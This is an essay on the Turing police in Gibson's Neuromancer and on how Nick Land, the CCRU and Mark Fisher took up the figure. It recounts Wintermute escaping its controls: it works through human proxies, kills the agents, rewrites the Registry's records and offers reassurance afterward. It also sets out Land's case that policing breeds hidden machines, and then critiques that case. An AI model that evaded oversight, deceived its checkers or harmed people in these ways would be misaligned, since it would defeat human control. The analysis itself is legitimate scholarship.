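# Neuromancer, Nick Land's "Turing cops" and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

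## Gibson's novel of 1984 and the Warwick group that took it up

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing police are agents of an international body called the Turing Registry. Their job is to keep track of artificial intelligences and stop any of them from making itself smarter, but one AI, Wintermute, gets past them. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land, then a lecturer at the University of Warwick, borrowed the police from the novel and used "Turing cops" as a name for human control over machine intelligence in general. Land sided with the machines, as did the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a small group of Warwick academics and graduate students who mixed philosophy with science fiction so thoroughly that the two were hard to tell apart.

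Gibson's Turing police are worth arguing over because he worked out who owns an AI, what caps its intelligence, who may arrest whom and on what charge, and how a patient machine could get round all these controls. People still cite the passages. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The blog post *Ahead of the Curve* (2023) set that warning beside an extract from the novel and wondered about living to see real Turing cops.

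The novel is a worked example, not evidence about real machines. Gibson knew little about computers when he wrote it, and twenty years later he attributed the book's longevity largely to that ignorance. The novel's details matter because later writers changed several of them.

### The Registry and its powers

The hero, Case, is a hacker who takes a job from a former soldier, Armitage, without knowing the target. He works with Molly, a hired fighter with blades under her fingernails, and the Flatline, a recording of the skills and habits of a dead hacker, McCoy Pauley. Two AIs turn out to be behind the job. Wintermute runs on a mainframe in Berne, and the other, in Rio de Janeiro, gives its name, Neuromancer, only late in the book. Both belong to Tessier-Ashpool, a reclusive family company that owns nearly all of Freeside, a resort in orbit.

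Control of AIs begins with the Turing Registry, which lists each AI's code name, number and owner. The Finn, a dealer in stolen software, gets Wintermute's entry in about ten minutes. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its mainframe and its original software. The Flatline finds this funny, and compares it to someone owning Case's brain and everything he knows while his thoughts have Swiss citizenship. Despite the citizenship, Case and his partners take it as common knowledge that the law allows an AI no autonomy.

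Wintermute's own hardware also limits it. The Flatline guesses that Armitage has hired Case to cut the "hard-wired shackles" that keep Wintermute from getting any smarter, and Wintermute later confirms that its hardware bars it from at least one piece of knowledge. An AI may work hard and earn money, even buy itself time to write cookbooks, but the moment it starts looking for ways to improve itself, "Turing'll wipe it."

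The novel's most quoted line on the subject describes how an AI would be wiped: "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." In plain terms, this is a kill switch, fitted in advance and out of the machine's control. Readers tend to picture an actual gun, but it may be a figure of speech, since an AI has no forehead and the speaker, a dead man's recorded personality, likes to joke.

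LitCharts, a study guide, defines the Turing police as an agency that keeps AIs from growing too powerful or self-aware. The second half of that goes beyond the offence that Gibson describes. When three agents, Michele, Roland and Pierre, arrest Case in his hotel room, the charge is conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence. They do not ask whether Wintermute is conscious. The law turns on capability, which somebody might hope to measure, and leaves awareness alone. (The Flatline, asked whether it is sentient itself, says that it feels that way and calls the matter a philosophical question.)

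Case asks whether the agents have any jurisdiction in Freeside. Roland answers that the treaties behind the Registry give its agents a great deal of flexibility, and that they create more when they need it. They offer Case a choice between giving evidence in Switzerland, at the trial of an AI, and facing charges in America over a raid that killed fourteen people. Michele soon narrows the choice to testifying in Geneva or being shot on the spot. She also gives the moral argument for the Registry. She tells Case that he has no care for his species, and that people dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years but only now can make one.

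According to the William Gibson Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, the Turing agents found Case through the back-street clinic in Chiba City that had repaired his damaged nervous system. The technique was so new that the clinic's owner applied for seven basic patents and ended up controlling three medical research consortiums. This made the Registry suspicious. The agents followed Case from there, lost him, picked him up again on the way to Istanbul and then learned that somebody had stolen the Flatline from a media company's library.

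The Flatline describes a hair trigger that works in a nanosecond, but the agents, who already know that Wintermute is plotting to enlarge itself, want witnesses and a trial. Gibson does not explain the difference. One reading that fits the text is that the trigger responds to an AI altering itself, and Wintermute has hired people instead.

### How Wintermute gets out

Wintermute first acquired Willis Corto, an American officer who had survived a betrayed raid on the Soviet Union and lost his mind. It reached him through a computer in a French hospital and built him a new personality, Armitage. Armitage could give orders, bargain and hand out cash, which an AI under suspicion could not safely do in its own name. He put sacs of slow poison in Case's arteries to keep him at work. Near the end of the novel, Corto's original personality resurfaced, and Wintermute killed him.

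Ownership gives the AI more cover. Case receives a Chinese military virus for breaking into Tessier-Ashpool's systems and has his computer trace the seller. The chain runs from a firm in Frankfurt to another in Berne and, after three more steps, to Tessier-Ashpool, so the family's own companies supplied the virus. The Flatline immediately sees how hard it would be to distinguish a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. Every AI is registered to an owner so that somebody will answer for it, but in Wintermute's case that ownership also makes the AI's purchases look like ordinary business.

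The police come close to stopping it only once, when they arrest Case. As the agents walk him over a footbridge, a pilotless aircraft from the resort's security system kills Pierre, hits the railing and sweeps Michele into the gorge below. A gardening robot drops out of a tree onto Roland. Wintermute later tells Case that it had no choice, and that the agents would have killed him without hesitation. The Flatline warns that more agents will come, and Armitage orders the break-in to start immediately.

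A computer terminal in the form of a jewelled head stands in a small room at the core of the family's villa. Somebody has to speak a password to it just as Case's virus breaks through the defences in cyberspace, the shared data landscape that hackers enter through their nervous systems. Wintermute, the AI, cannot learn the password, and says that it still could not know it if Case told it. Nor can it open the mechanical lock on the room's door, so it arranged for the key to be available. Some twenty years earlier, it saw somebody lose the key, got an eight-year-old boy to leave it in a drawer, and killed the boy so that nobody else would find it.

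The AI Neuromancer fights the merger by trapping Case on a simulated beach with a copy of his dead girlfriend and inviting him to stay, but he walks away. That leaves Lady 3Jane Tessier-Ashpool, the only member of the family awake in the villa, who knows the word but expects trouble with Turing if she gives it up. While Molly has her hands around 3Jane's throat, Case shouts that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but that it will change something. He tells 3Jane that if she refuses, she will end up like her father, tearing down walls and building them back tighter. 3Jane gives in and sings three notes.

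The safeguard works technically to the end, since Wintermute never guesses the word or extracts it from a file. But the designers made a human being the final barrier, and she is frightened, curious and bored with her family. Case's argument does not depend on whether the release is safe, which he admits he cannot tell.

Gibson traces Wintermute's wish to merge with another AI, Neuromancer, to 3Jane's mother, Marie-France Tessier-Ashpool, who commissioned both. She imagined the family living in symbiosis with the AIs, as parts of one immortal entity that would leave its conscious decisions to the machines. Her husband could not accept this and strangled her. 3Jane suspects that both AIs grew out of capacities her mother had ordered into the original software. Case concludes at the end that Marie-France "must have built something into Wintermute", a compulsion to free itself and unite with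 Neuromancer. The story never confirms his inference, but if he is right, Wintermute's escape carries out her design rather than an ambition it developed by itself. Land would give the drive a quite different source. Plot summaries sometimes add that the family split one AI in two to stay within Turing law, but 3Jane gives no such reason when she explains her mother's plan.

The merged AI first pays its helpers and alters the Registry's records, among other things, so that no evidence of the crime survives. Later it appears on a wall screen in Case's hotel room and says it is no longer Wintermute but "the matrix", the whole of cyberspace. Case asks whether it runs the world now, or is God. "Things aren't different," it answers. "Things are things." It spends its time talking to its own kind, having found another such mind in signals from the Centauri system recorded in the 1970s. Case buys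 new organs and a new computer and goes back to work.

Neither the disaster Michele feared nor any liberation arrives in the book. But the reassurance deserves some suspicion, because it comes from the AI itself, in a private conversation, shortly after it has rewritten the files of the only body responsible for checking.

### The unit at Warwick

*Renegade Academia*, by the music journalist Simon Reynolds (1999), is the fullest early report on the people who took up Gibson's story. By its own account, the CCRU began in October 1995. Warwick had recruited Sadie Plant, a theorist of digital culture, from Birmingham as a research fellow and promised her a research centre, and she brought some of her graduate students. Land, already at Warwick, was her main ally. The group's members included Steve Goodman, Anna Greenspan, Suzanne Livingston and Mark Fisher, who later became a well-known cultural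 critic.

Warwick seems to have expected Internet studies. Instead, the group held conferences with DJs, produced a journal in a style closer to hallucination than to scholarship, and did doctoral work that crossed so many disciplines that Plant had trouble finding external examiners. One member of the Philosophy Department objected to Livingston's thesis by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism. The group called its writing "theory-fiction", meaning philosophical claims in the form of stories, or stories treated as theory. According to Reynolds, the group wanted academic prose to have the rush of *Neuromancer* and the film *Blade Runner*.

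Plant resigned unexpectedly in March 1997, before anyone had finished the paperwork for the centre. Land took over as director while the university wound the unit down. Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that the CCRU had never officially existed, although an office fifty metres down the corridor had its name on the door. The final break followed in the autumn, when the group held its Virotechnics conference off campus. Land left his lectureship at the end of that academic year. His work did not count as philosophy when the department assessed its publications, and he felt obliged to go. The others carried on from rooms above a shop in nearby Leamington Spa. They became increasingly absorbed in numerology and the occult, which Plant declined to take up.

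Land wrote about the Turing cops before the CCRU existed, though it is easy to credit the unit with the idea. His two best-known essays on them are "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown" (1994), the second of which the unit published in 1997.

Plant told Reynolds that she regarded novelists like Gibson as "more reliable witnesses" than theorists, because novelists have no axe to grind. Land went further and called Marx a science fiction writer. Plant has a point about theorists, but the needs of a plot also bias novelists, and Gibson's plot depends on Wintermute escaping its constraints.

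### Feedback and deterritorialization

The Warwick writers took much of their vocabulary from two sources. One was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which the output of a process returns as input and affects what the process does next.

Feedback is called negative when it works against a change; the word implies no disapproval. A thermostat, the usual example, turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up, so the temperature stays near the setting.

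Positive feedback strengthens the change that set it off. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, which the loudspeaker plays back louder. The microphone then picks up the louder sound, and the cycle repeats. If each pass makes the signal ten per cent stronger, fifty passes make it about 117 times as strong. A runaway process can still reach a limit, as the howl in a real hall does when the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

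In these terms, an AI that uses its intelligence to raise its intelligence is a positive feedback loop, and the Turing police supply negative feedback. Their method is crude, because the shotgun only destroys, whereas a thermostat corrects the room's temperature. Wiener favoured negative feedback. Plant and Land reversed his preference in their 1992 essay "Cyberpositive", where they celebrated the tendency of markets to run away from attempts to control them. The cultural historian Judith Williamson, who clashed with the group in public, called this "inevitabilism". Reynolds reports her complaint that talk of flows and runaway processes leaves out human agency and excuses everybody from moral responsibility. Her objection is fair, since describing a process as a feedback loop does not show that nobody could have stopped it.

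The other source was the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and his co-author, the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, whose word "deterritorialization" appears throughout the Warwick texts. It means loosening something from the place, rules and owners that used to hold it fixed, and Deleuze and Guattari thought that markets do this constantly. For example, one village may cook a dish for one saint's day, from a recipe passed from mother to daughter. Once a food company sells it frozen, anyone can eat it anywhere, on any day, without knowing the saint or the village, and cooks in other countries can change the recipe as they like. Deleuze and Guattari added that such things seldom stay loose for long, and in this example the company will probably register a trademark, which ties the dish to an owner again.

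## The Turing cops in Land's essays of 1993 and 1994

Land published "Machinic Desire" in the journal *Textual Practice* in 1993, and the Turing cops appear in it only once. In the last paragraph, he lists things that are suddenly everywhere as the machines take over, including "Wintermute-wasted Turing-cops", which he puts between "teraflops" (a measure of computing speed) and "sensitive silicon". The cops are already dead when Land mentions them, and he does not explain who they were or how they lost, so a reader who did not know Gibson would be baffled. Most of the essay is about a larger security apparatus, to which Land attached the Turing cops a year later.

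### Replicants and the Human Security System

The essay, which Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier reprinted in Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), draws more on Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* than on Gibson. It opens with an early scene from the film in which an examiner checks the eyes of a man who may be a replicant, an artificial human built for work off Earth. When the examiner asks about his mother, the man shoots him. Land then imagines the replicants returning from exile to overthrow the "human security system".

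He calls the parts of this system pods, for "Politically Organized Defensive Systems", and models them on the Greek city-state. A pod has a boundary and a chain of command, and it admits things from outside only after they have taken a form it recognises. States, families and individual selves are all pods. By this definition, Gibson's agent Michele, who accuses Case of not caring for his species, has the same job as a border guard or a strict father. In "Circuitries" (1992), another essay in *Fanged Noumena*, Land traces the Human Security System to the French playwright Antonin Artaud, who in 1947 described the wars that American industry would need to fight to defend itself.

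Land uses Freud to locate the system's weak point. Freud pictured the simplest organism as a blob with a toughened skin that protects it from outside shocks, but it has no protection from its own drives. For Land this organism is a miniature state, "relatively secure against external assault, but vulnerable to insurgency". If a hostile intelligence grows out of the economy, police who watch the border are looking for it in the wrong place.

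He does think that it grows there. He writes that what people know as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial ...", which has to build itself from its enemy's resources. In "Cyberpositive", Plant and Land call this reversed process an "anastrophe", the future coming together, as opposed to a catastrophe, which is the past coming apart. People living through one cannot tell which it is. Taken literally, the idea requires effects to come before their causes. A weaker version describes ordinary investment, in which people lend money against machines that do not exist yet, and so the machines get built. In that version, the cause is an expectation that people already hold.

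Land also has a model of takeover that doesn't involve time travel. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that life began with clay crystals that copied their own patterns. In his account, some crystals produced carbon molecules, which at first depended on the crystals, then took over more of the copying and finally did without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Land quotes, thought machines were about to replace biological life in a similar way. Cairns-Smith's account remains a hypothesis, but it shows how a thing could help make its own successor without anyone intending it.

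Land therefore advised freeing markets further and resisting socialist regulation. According to Mackay and Brassier, this advice outraged Marxists in particular.

### The police in "Meltdown"

Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk at Virtual Futures, a conference at Warwick, in May 1994. The CCRU printed it in winter 1997 in the first issue of its journal, which Peter Heft reissued in 2024 as part of the CCRU's *Abstract Culture*. "Meltdown" consists of short blocks of text with few steps connecting them. In the first block, a runaway process of technology and capital, under way since the Renaissance, captures the Earth. As "markets learn to manufacture intelligence", politicians become more paranoid and try to gain control.

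Land's "Meltdown" gives an unusually exact timetable. It lists thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by dots. The gaps shrink from 256 years to 1, each half the one before. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps (half a year, a quarter and so on) add up to one more year, so infinitely many thresholds fit in before 2012. Mackay and Brassier also give 2012 as the end point. Land adds that nothing human makes it out of the near future, but 2012 passed without this happening. He never says what happened in 1756 or 1884, or what the sequence measures, and an author who picks his own milestones can make almost any history appear to accelerate like this.

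The Turing cops first appear soon afterwards. Land expects AI to arrive as "a feminized alien grasped as property", which he also describes, more crudely, as a female slave who horrifies her owners and is chained up in "Asimov-ROM". It will surface in a war zone "with the Turing cops already waiting", so it "has to be cunning from the start".

ROM is read-only memory, which the maker fixes and the machine cannot rewrite. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have laws built into their brains that forbid them to harm people and make them obey orders. Asimov-ROM is therefore obedience that a machine cannot unlearn. Wintermute has no such laws. Its shackles limit how intelligent it can become, but they don't stop it from killing several people. Land has added fixed obedience to Gibson's cap on intelligence. These are different safeguards, since a machine could have either without the other. Land also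 applies the idea of ROM to people, treating scriptures, rituals and traditions as instructions that authority has burned into their heads.

The female slave resembles a figure in Plant's cyberfeminism, her theory of what women and machines have in common. Lê (2022) explains in *The Most Radical Philosopher* that Plant linked the two because men had traditionally treated both as means to their own ends, with no rational agency or fixed identity. In her theory, as machines escaped men's control, so would the qualities men had labelled feminine. Lê's earlier article, *Slave, sister, sexborg, sphinx* (2019), traces four feminine figures in Land's philosophy, including a slave, as agents of an attack on human-centred and male-centred thinking. It is hard to say whether Plant influenced Land or the reverse, since Land was already casting women as revolutionaries in the 1980s, as the media theorist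 McKenzie Wark recounts in *On Nick Land* (2017).

Paasonen (2018) objects to Plant's version, in which the liberation happens automatically. Plant counted part-time and discontinuous work among the signs of "feminisation", a kind of progress for which women were already prepared. Paasonen asks who is likely to profit from a future of uncertain and often badly paid jobs. The same question applies to Land's slave, who must belong to somebody. Wark notices that the line about property still treats capital as a restraint on AI, and that Land never follows this up. This omission is serious, because an owner who has paid for a machine usually wants it to obey, which creates a market for ways to control AI as well as for intelligence.

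The Turing cops return in a passage about two kinds of AI. "Formalist" AI follows rules that programmers write down. An expert system for doctors, for example, may contain the rule that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis. "Connectionist" AI, or a neural network, consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns from examples by adjusting those strengths, so nobody writes the rules. Land considers formalist AI caged and connectionist AI "explosive and opportunistic", because nobody can predict the behaviour of a connectionist system from a theory. The Turing cops therefore have to treat the emergence of a mind on the network as the "ultimate nuclear accident", in which self-copying software sets off a chain reaction in society.

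Land backed the right kind of AI, since the large language models of the 2020s are neural networks, and their makers cannot predict what they will do just by inspecting them. His contrast also raises a problem for Asimov-ROM, although he does not draw the connection. If nobody writes the rules, there is no obvious place to put a rule about obedience. But being unpredictable does not make a network explosive, because a trained network is a file of numbers that stays the same until somebody trains it again or it gets the means to change itself. On the nuclear accident, Land does not accuse the police of exaggerating and grants that there is "reason enough for anxiety". He is closer to Michele on the facts than one might expect, though they disagree about whose side to take.

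In the last passage Land tells the reader, "you have just iced three Turing cops". The reader is now a schizophrenic, HIV-positive trans sex worker in Los Angeles, of Chinese and Latino descent, high on invented drugs and with implanted mirrored lenses like those of Gibson's Molly. In the novel, three agents also arrest Case, but Wintermute's machines kill them while he looks on. In Land's passage a human kills the agents, with a gun that Land calls "highly cinematic". Land has chosen a character whom nearly every pod would shut out. Wark complains more generally that familiar Western fantasies about outsiders return in Land's writing, and this character looks like one of them.

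The shooting is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because it would be unnecessary if the runaway process wins by itself. Mackay and Brassier recognise this tension, writing that Land rejected the idea that human will drives the process but still wanted to help speed it up.

### Does control have to fail?

Land never sets out his case against the Turing cops step by step. Put together from these essays, it runs roughly as follows:

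1. Markets produce machine intelligence by positive feedback, each gain helping to pay for the next.
2. Laws and police control it by negative feedback.
3. Policing favours the machines that hide.
4. So control fails.

The claim about markets has some merit. Firms treat machines as a substitute for wages, and can spend what they save on better machines. Land also appeals to the economics of increasing returns, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. But increasing returns can stop a market from changing. Once everybody has learned the same keyboard layout, a better one is hard to introduce. Economists call this lock-in, and Land includes it in his list of runaway effects without asking whether it might slow the process down. Markets have not developed technology alone, either. Wark points out that established institutions, the kind Land despises, designed and built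 the internet.

The second premise is weaker. In "Machinic Desire" Land recognises only positive and negative feedback, and he assigns government to the negative kind. But at the start of "Meltdown" he writes that deregulation and the state "arms-race each other into cyberspace", and an arms race is positive feedback on both sides. A police force that buys better computers whenever the machines improve does not work like a thermostat, and Land gives no reason why it must fall behind.

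Negative feedback can sometimes control positive feedback, as it does in a nuclear power station, which runs on a chain reaction. If each splitting atom sets off 1.01 others on average, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand rounds, while at 0.99 it almost dies out. Operators keep the average at one, and most reactors run for decades without melting down. Control depends on how fast the loop grows and how quickly somebody can measure and correct it. AI might well grow too fast for any police force to control, but Land would have to compare those speeds to show it, and he offers only the calendar that ended in 2012.

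An AI with aims of its own, like Wintermute, has an obvious reason to hide if it understands that the Turing cops would stop it. But concealment can also spread among things that have no aims. Late in "Meltdown" Land advises anyone interested in the future of war to study bacteria, which have met antibiotics with infiltration and "cryptographic subtlety". Bacteria do this without planning it. The drug kills the susceptible ones, the rest multiply, and after enough rounds most of the colony is resistant. Unobtrusive machines could become common in the same way if they vary and copy themselves, and if enough of them survive repeated purges.

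So policing can select for concealment even if the machines have no aims. But selection takes several rounds, so it cannot explain why the first AI to surface would be cunning "from the start", before any purges have happened. Land needs an AI with aims to explain that, and it is unclear where those aims come from. In the novel, the most likely source is Marie-France Tessier-Ashpool, who commissioned the software. Land attributes desire to the whole techno-economic process and calls it "efficient and not aspirational", which does not explain why a particular machine would aim to avoid being caught.

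Even if selection works as Land supposes, the police may make people safer. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 AIs misbehave openly, another 10 misbehave in secret, and the police remove the 90. The remaining offenders are all hidden, but the number of offenders has fallen from 100 to 10. People end up less safe only if the 10 multiply or can do more damage than the 90 would have done.

Control could also succeed by outlasting the runaway. A bacterial colony starves when it has eaten everything in its dish, and at Chernobyl the molten fuel flowed into the rooms below and solidified. Land had already addressed this difficulty in "Circuitries", where he quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre giving the standard warning that unchecked positive feedback eventually destroys the system. Land replies that Sayre and others confuse two kinds of runaway. A short-range runaway produces more and more of the same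 until it collapses. A long-range runaway redesigns itself as it goes, so the system that survives is different from the one that began. The history of steam power is a fair illustration, though not one Land uses. Early engines pumped water out of coal mines, which yielded more coal for more engines. Engineers got past one limit after another by changing the engine, whereas feedback in a loudspeaker has no way to change the amplifier that limits it.

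This distinction is real, and it counters the view that all positive feedback must quickly burn out, but it does not show that AI or capitalism belongs to the long-range kind. The two kinds look alike in their early stages, and we learn which kind a process was when it reaches the next limit. Land's own examples of long-range runaway are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Only the last comes from physics. A simple case is the rolling cells that form in a pan of heated oil, which disappear when the heat is turned off. Oddly, Land places his dates in "Meltdown" on a "logistic curve", which in mathematics describes growth that flattens out as it nears a limit, though he may only be punning on logistics.

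Land would probably not care if the runaway destroyed the people and institutions that carried it. Mackay and Brassier explain that he rejected the view, common among readers of Deleuze and Guattari, that a system must keep some minimum balance while it changes. But a process that still depends on people can end itself by destroying them too soon. Land writes in "Meltdown" that "intelligent infections tend their hosts". On that principle, a successful AI would look after its engineers and customers until it could manage without them, as the carbon molecules did with the clay. That would give the Turing police some time to act, perhaps a good deal.

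### The futuristic flu

Land quotes one opponent, the science fiction scholar Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, at length in "Meltdown". In his 1992 essay "Futuristic Flu, or, The Revenge of the Future", Csicsery-Ronay describes a sickness of the imagination in which a distant future infects the present and copies itself there until people can no longer imagine anything else. He objects that the flu robs later generations of their part in history, which he understands as parents and teachers passing wisdom and trust on to children and students. He calls the flu a weapon that psychopathic children have sent against their narcissistic parents.

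Land finds some insight in this, along with confusion and "profound conservatism". His direct answer is "It's war." He accepts the diagnosis and sides with the children. He comes closer to giving a reason just before the quotation, where he argues that only a person insulated from an infection could judge it from outside, so the final test of a virus is how well it spreads. This does not follow, because a doctor with flu can still tell that flu is bad for people. The test would also justify the Turing police if they were winning.

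Land makes a better reply at the end of the essay, without naming Csicsery-Ronay. He argues that schools and universities pass off privilege as wisdom and prevent people from learning, because learning would mean giving up control to the future. Part of this is plausible. But Csicsery-Ronay also worried that people would lose the chance to choose what comes next, and Land's invasion from the future gives students no more choice than their teachers.

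## Wintermute as a visitor from the future: "CyberGothic" and the CCRU's theory of fiction

In "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown", Land used the police from Gibson's novel but little else. His one sustained reading of the book is the essay "CyberGothic", which Dixon and Cassidy (1998) printed under the heading "Anarcho-materialism" in *Virtual Futures*, a collection that shares its name with the Warwick conference.

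Land's central claim is that human history gets as far as Gibson's mid-twenty-first century only because the police protect it ("Turing Security ices machine intelligence"), and that "Wintermute is from the future to sort that out."

Land thinks the Turing police, whom most readers take as one feature of Gibson's world among many, are the reason there is still a human world to describe. This is a sharp observation about the plot. A machine in the novel can build a man a new personality and run a criminal conspiracy across several countries, so something must be holding the machines back if human hackers still find work.

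"Ice", short for intrusion countermeasures electronics, is Gibson's word for the software that guards data. Land also takes the word literally. The law freezes intelligence at a permitted level, much as old Ashpool, the head of the family that owns Wintermute, has himself frozen between periods awake. Land calls the power behind this freezing "Monopod", apparently the many pods of "Machinic Desire" fused into one. It prevents meltdown, the runaway process he had described in "Meltdown".

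### What "from the future" could mean

According to *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on Land's theory of time, Land claims that the future is as real as the past and can interfere with the present. In "CyberGothic" Land writes that the future he has in mind already drives what happens now, rather than lying "further up the road of linear time". So when Molly and Case break into the family's villa, the outcome of the break-in guides them, even though they bring it about.

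Gibson offers a more ordinary explanation. When Case asks who will be left to pay him after the merger, Wintermute says it is under a compulsion it has never understood, like a salmon that has to swim upstream. A salmon has that compulsion because its ancestors made the same journey and bred, and Wintermute's probably comes from Marie-France's design. Anything with a built-in goal will look, from outside, as if a future event were drawing it on. Land needs an example of behaviour that a built-in goal could not explain, and the novel doesn't contain one.

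Wintermute also predicts events poorly for a visitor from the future. It judges that Molly is unlikely to walk in on Ashpool's suicide, but she does. Peter Riviera, a performer it recruited to win over 3Jane, turns against it. The AI Neuromancer sees further. It tells Case that it foresaw his girlfriend's death in such things as the code of a door lock and an account with a shirtmaker, and that it reads these patterns far better than Wintermute can. Neuromancer, which Land casts as a policeman, therefore has a better claim than Wintermute to inside knowledge of the future.

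### The policeman, the weapon and the nest

Land calls the AI Neuromancer a "cop" and an "Oedipus-analogue". In Deleuze and Guattari, "Oedipus" is roughly the family training that turns desire into a private, obedient self. Neuromancer stands for personality and immortality, which Land dismisses as "madness and lies", whereas Wintermute is "intelligence without self, mind like a wasp nest". On this reading, Neuromancer serves the same purpose as the Turing police, but works from inside the machine by offering it a self.

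The contrast between the two AIs is present in Gibson's novel. Wintermute admits that it doesn't have much of a personality and has to borrow people's faces to talk to Case, while the AI Neuromancer needs no mask and calls personality its medium. But Neuromancer resists the merger because it expects to die in it, at least "in one sense", so it seems to act more out of fear for itself than as a guard. Land also writes that Kuang, the Chinese virus, deletes Neuromancer. In the book, Wintermute meshes with Neuromancer, whose grinning boy's face Case glimpses in cyberspace on the last page. Land dismisses the "cute version", in which Wintermute is looking for its perfect match, though that version is closer to what Gibson wrote.

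Land's reading of Armitage, the officer whom Wintermute rebuilt, is better supported. Land calls him a weapon, with no desires of his own and Wintermute's revolt in place of a self. Case similarly thinks of him as a mechanism. But Land says that Wintermute discards Armitage once he has recruited the others, and omits the return of Corto, the officer's original self. Wintermute had failed to erase Corto, which is a problem for a reading in which human selves are flimsy and machines can overwrite them.

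Land draws most heavily on the image of the wasps' nest. Case once burned a nest outside his window after a wasp stung his then-girlfriend. It broke open, and he saw rows of cells holding every stage from egg to wasp, like a machine gun made of living things. When he later dreams of the nest, it has the Tessier-Ashpool logo on it. Land interprets the dream as a transmission from Wintermute, which the novel confirms. In his reading, the wasps emerge one after another like bullets, just as the family produces numbered clones (hence the name 3Jane). He also connects the nest's ability to swarm with Wintermute, which is ready to do the same.

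Ashpool is over two hundred years old, counting the time he spent frozen, and he wakes to kill one of his cloned daughters and arrange his own death. Case notices that an ordinary corporation replaces its dead executives and carries on, while Tessier-Ashpool is "an atavism, a clan". In "CyberGothic", Land concludes that the family's property arrangements keep Wintermute "shackled to a reproductive family", so a machine that could become anything has to spend its time prolonging the family's bloodline. Land is returning to the question of ownership, which he had dropped in "Meltdown", but he blames the family more than ownership itself, and nothing in the novel suggests that an ordinary corporation would have let Wintermute go.

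Even so, the hive was a human idea. According to Gibson, the nest stands for the structure of information that Case finally glimpses, which 3Jane's dead mother had built. 3Jane also uses the words "a hive" for what her mother wanted the family to become. Land wants the swarm to be Wintermute's way out of human inheritance, but in the book it is part of that inheritance. He quotes the line about the dead mother without discussing it.

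### Using a novel and interpreting it

The ending is harder to reconcile with Land's reading, because the merger leaves human life much as it was. Land's answer is that the awakening of the matrix as a person is the "storyline of ultramodern human security", and that "Gibson has been hacked by the future", is scared and is trying to run. This makes his reading impossible to refute from the novel, because he can attribute any passage that supports it to the future speaking through Gibson and any passage that contradicts it to Gibson's fear.

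One exchange near the end of the novel does support part of Land's reading. Case asks the merged AI whether it is what 3Jane's mother wanted, and it replies that she "couldn't imagine what I'd be like". So even if Gibson means us to believe that she designed the drive, she did not design the result. Even without any influence from the future, Land's reading is still right that whoever builds a goal into a machine may have very little idea of what will come of it.

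A defender could say that checking Land's reading against Gibson's novel misses the point, because Land is using the novel and not interpreting it. There is good evidence for that. "CyberGothic" claims near its start that markets, desire and science fiction are all "parts of the infrastructure", which puts novels among the things that keep an economy running, like roads. Land also refuses to treat the nest as a metaphor, and he cuts Gibson's sentences together with Kant's and with those of the novelist Kathy Acker, who had already rewritten parts of *Neuromancer*.

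This defence is fair and resolves most of the discrepancies, but if Land may change the novel as he likes, he cannot also use it as evidence. The claim that only policing stands between people and runaway machine intelligence then needs support from outside the book. The essay offers little, and one passage it borrows counts against his argument. Land quotes at length from K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who expected fixed walls to fail against dangerous self-copying machines and proposed defences that would hunt them down as white blood cells do, in effect a police force that moves with its targets. Land sets the passage beside the Tessier-Ashpools and never explains why such a force wouldn't work.

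### Fisher's flatline

Mark Fisher, another member of the CCRU, read the same novel more patiently in his Warwick doctoral thesis, *Flatline Constructs* (Fisher, 1999). He calls his approach "Gothic materialism" because he keeps the Gothic interest in things that move when they ought to lie still, but drops the supernatural. This leaves a single material world with no firm line between the living and the non-living, which he calls the flatline, after Gibson's dead hacker. Fisher asks whether we might be as "dead" as machines, rather than the more usual question of whether machines might be alive.

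Fisher supports this claim, which sounds like a pose, with a good example from Wiener. Wartime aircrews blamed gremlins for the behaviour of their planes. Engineers had shaped the wings to steady the aircraft, so a pilot who forced it into an unusual manoeuvre felt it push back, much as a stubborn person might. The wing is neither alive nor conscious, but it does resist the pilot. Fisher calls this agency and insists that it requires neither life nor a self-reflective mind. Gibson's Turing law draws a similar distinction, since it takes no account of consciousness.

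Fisher reads the novel as a contrast between two ways of continuing to exist. Ashpool tries to go on as himself, through cloning and freezing, and ends up in a kind of living death. Wintermute cannot breed, so it spreads by making alliances, like the demons of old theology. Fisher takes from Wiener the principle that whatever a machine uses is part of the machine, and concludes that Case, Molly and Armitage are parts of Wintermute while they work for it. He answers "Neither and both" to the question of whether Wintermute is the hardware in Berne or the software. He identifies it with the whole event of the escape, which would mean that the Turing Registry is tracking the wrong thing.

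The Turing cops appear in a footnote. Alan Turing proposed that a machine that could pass for a human in conversation should count as thinking. Fisher remarks that a machine would have to be a fool to want to pass, because passing would mark it as a threat for Turing cops to hunt down. He is joking, but if machines are punished for passing the test, it will mostly catch those that don't understand its purpose.

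Fisher quotes Land on the nest with approval, but he reads Wintermute differently. He describes a pact rather than an invasion and counts Marie-France as the first person to enter it, which gives her a place in his account that she lacks in Land's. (He also says that Wintermute has no parentage, which is hard to reconcile with her having commissioned it.) He does not make the AI Neuromancer a policeman either, pointing out that it calls itself a demon, which puts it on the same side of the law as Wintermute. He openly disagrees with Land about the replicants of *Blade Runner*. Land treats them as agents of revolution, but Fisher objects that by the end of the film they have won some moral credit and are condemned to an early death.

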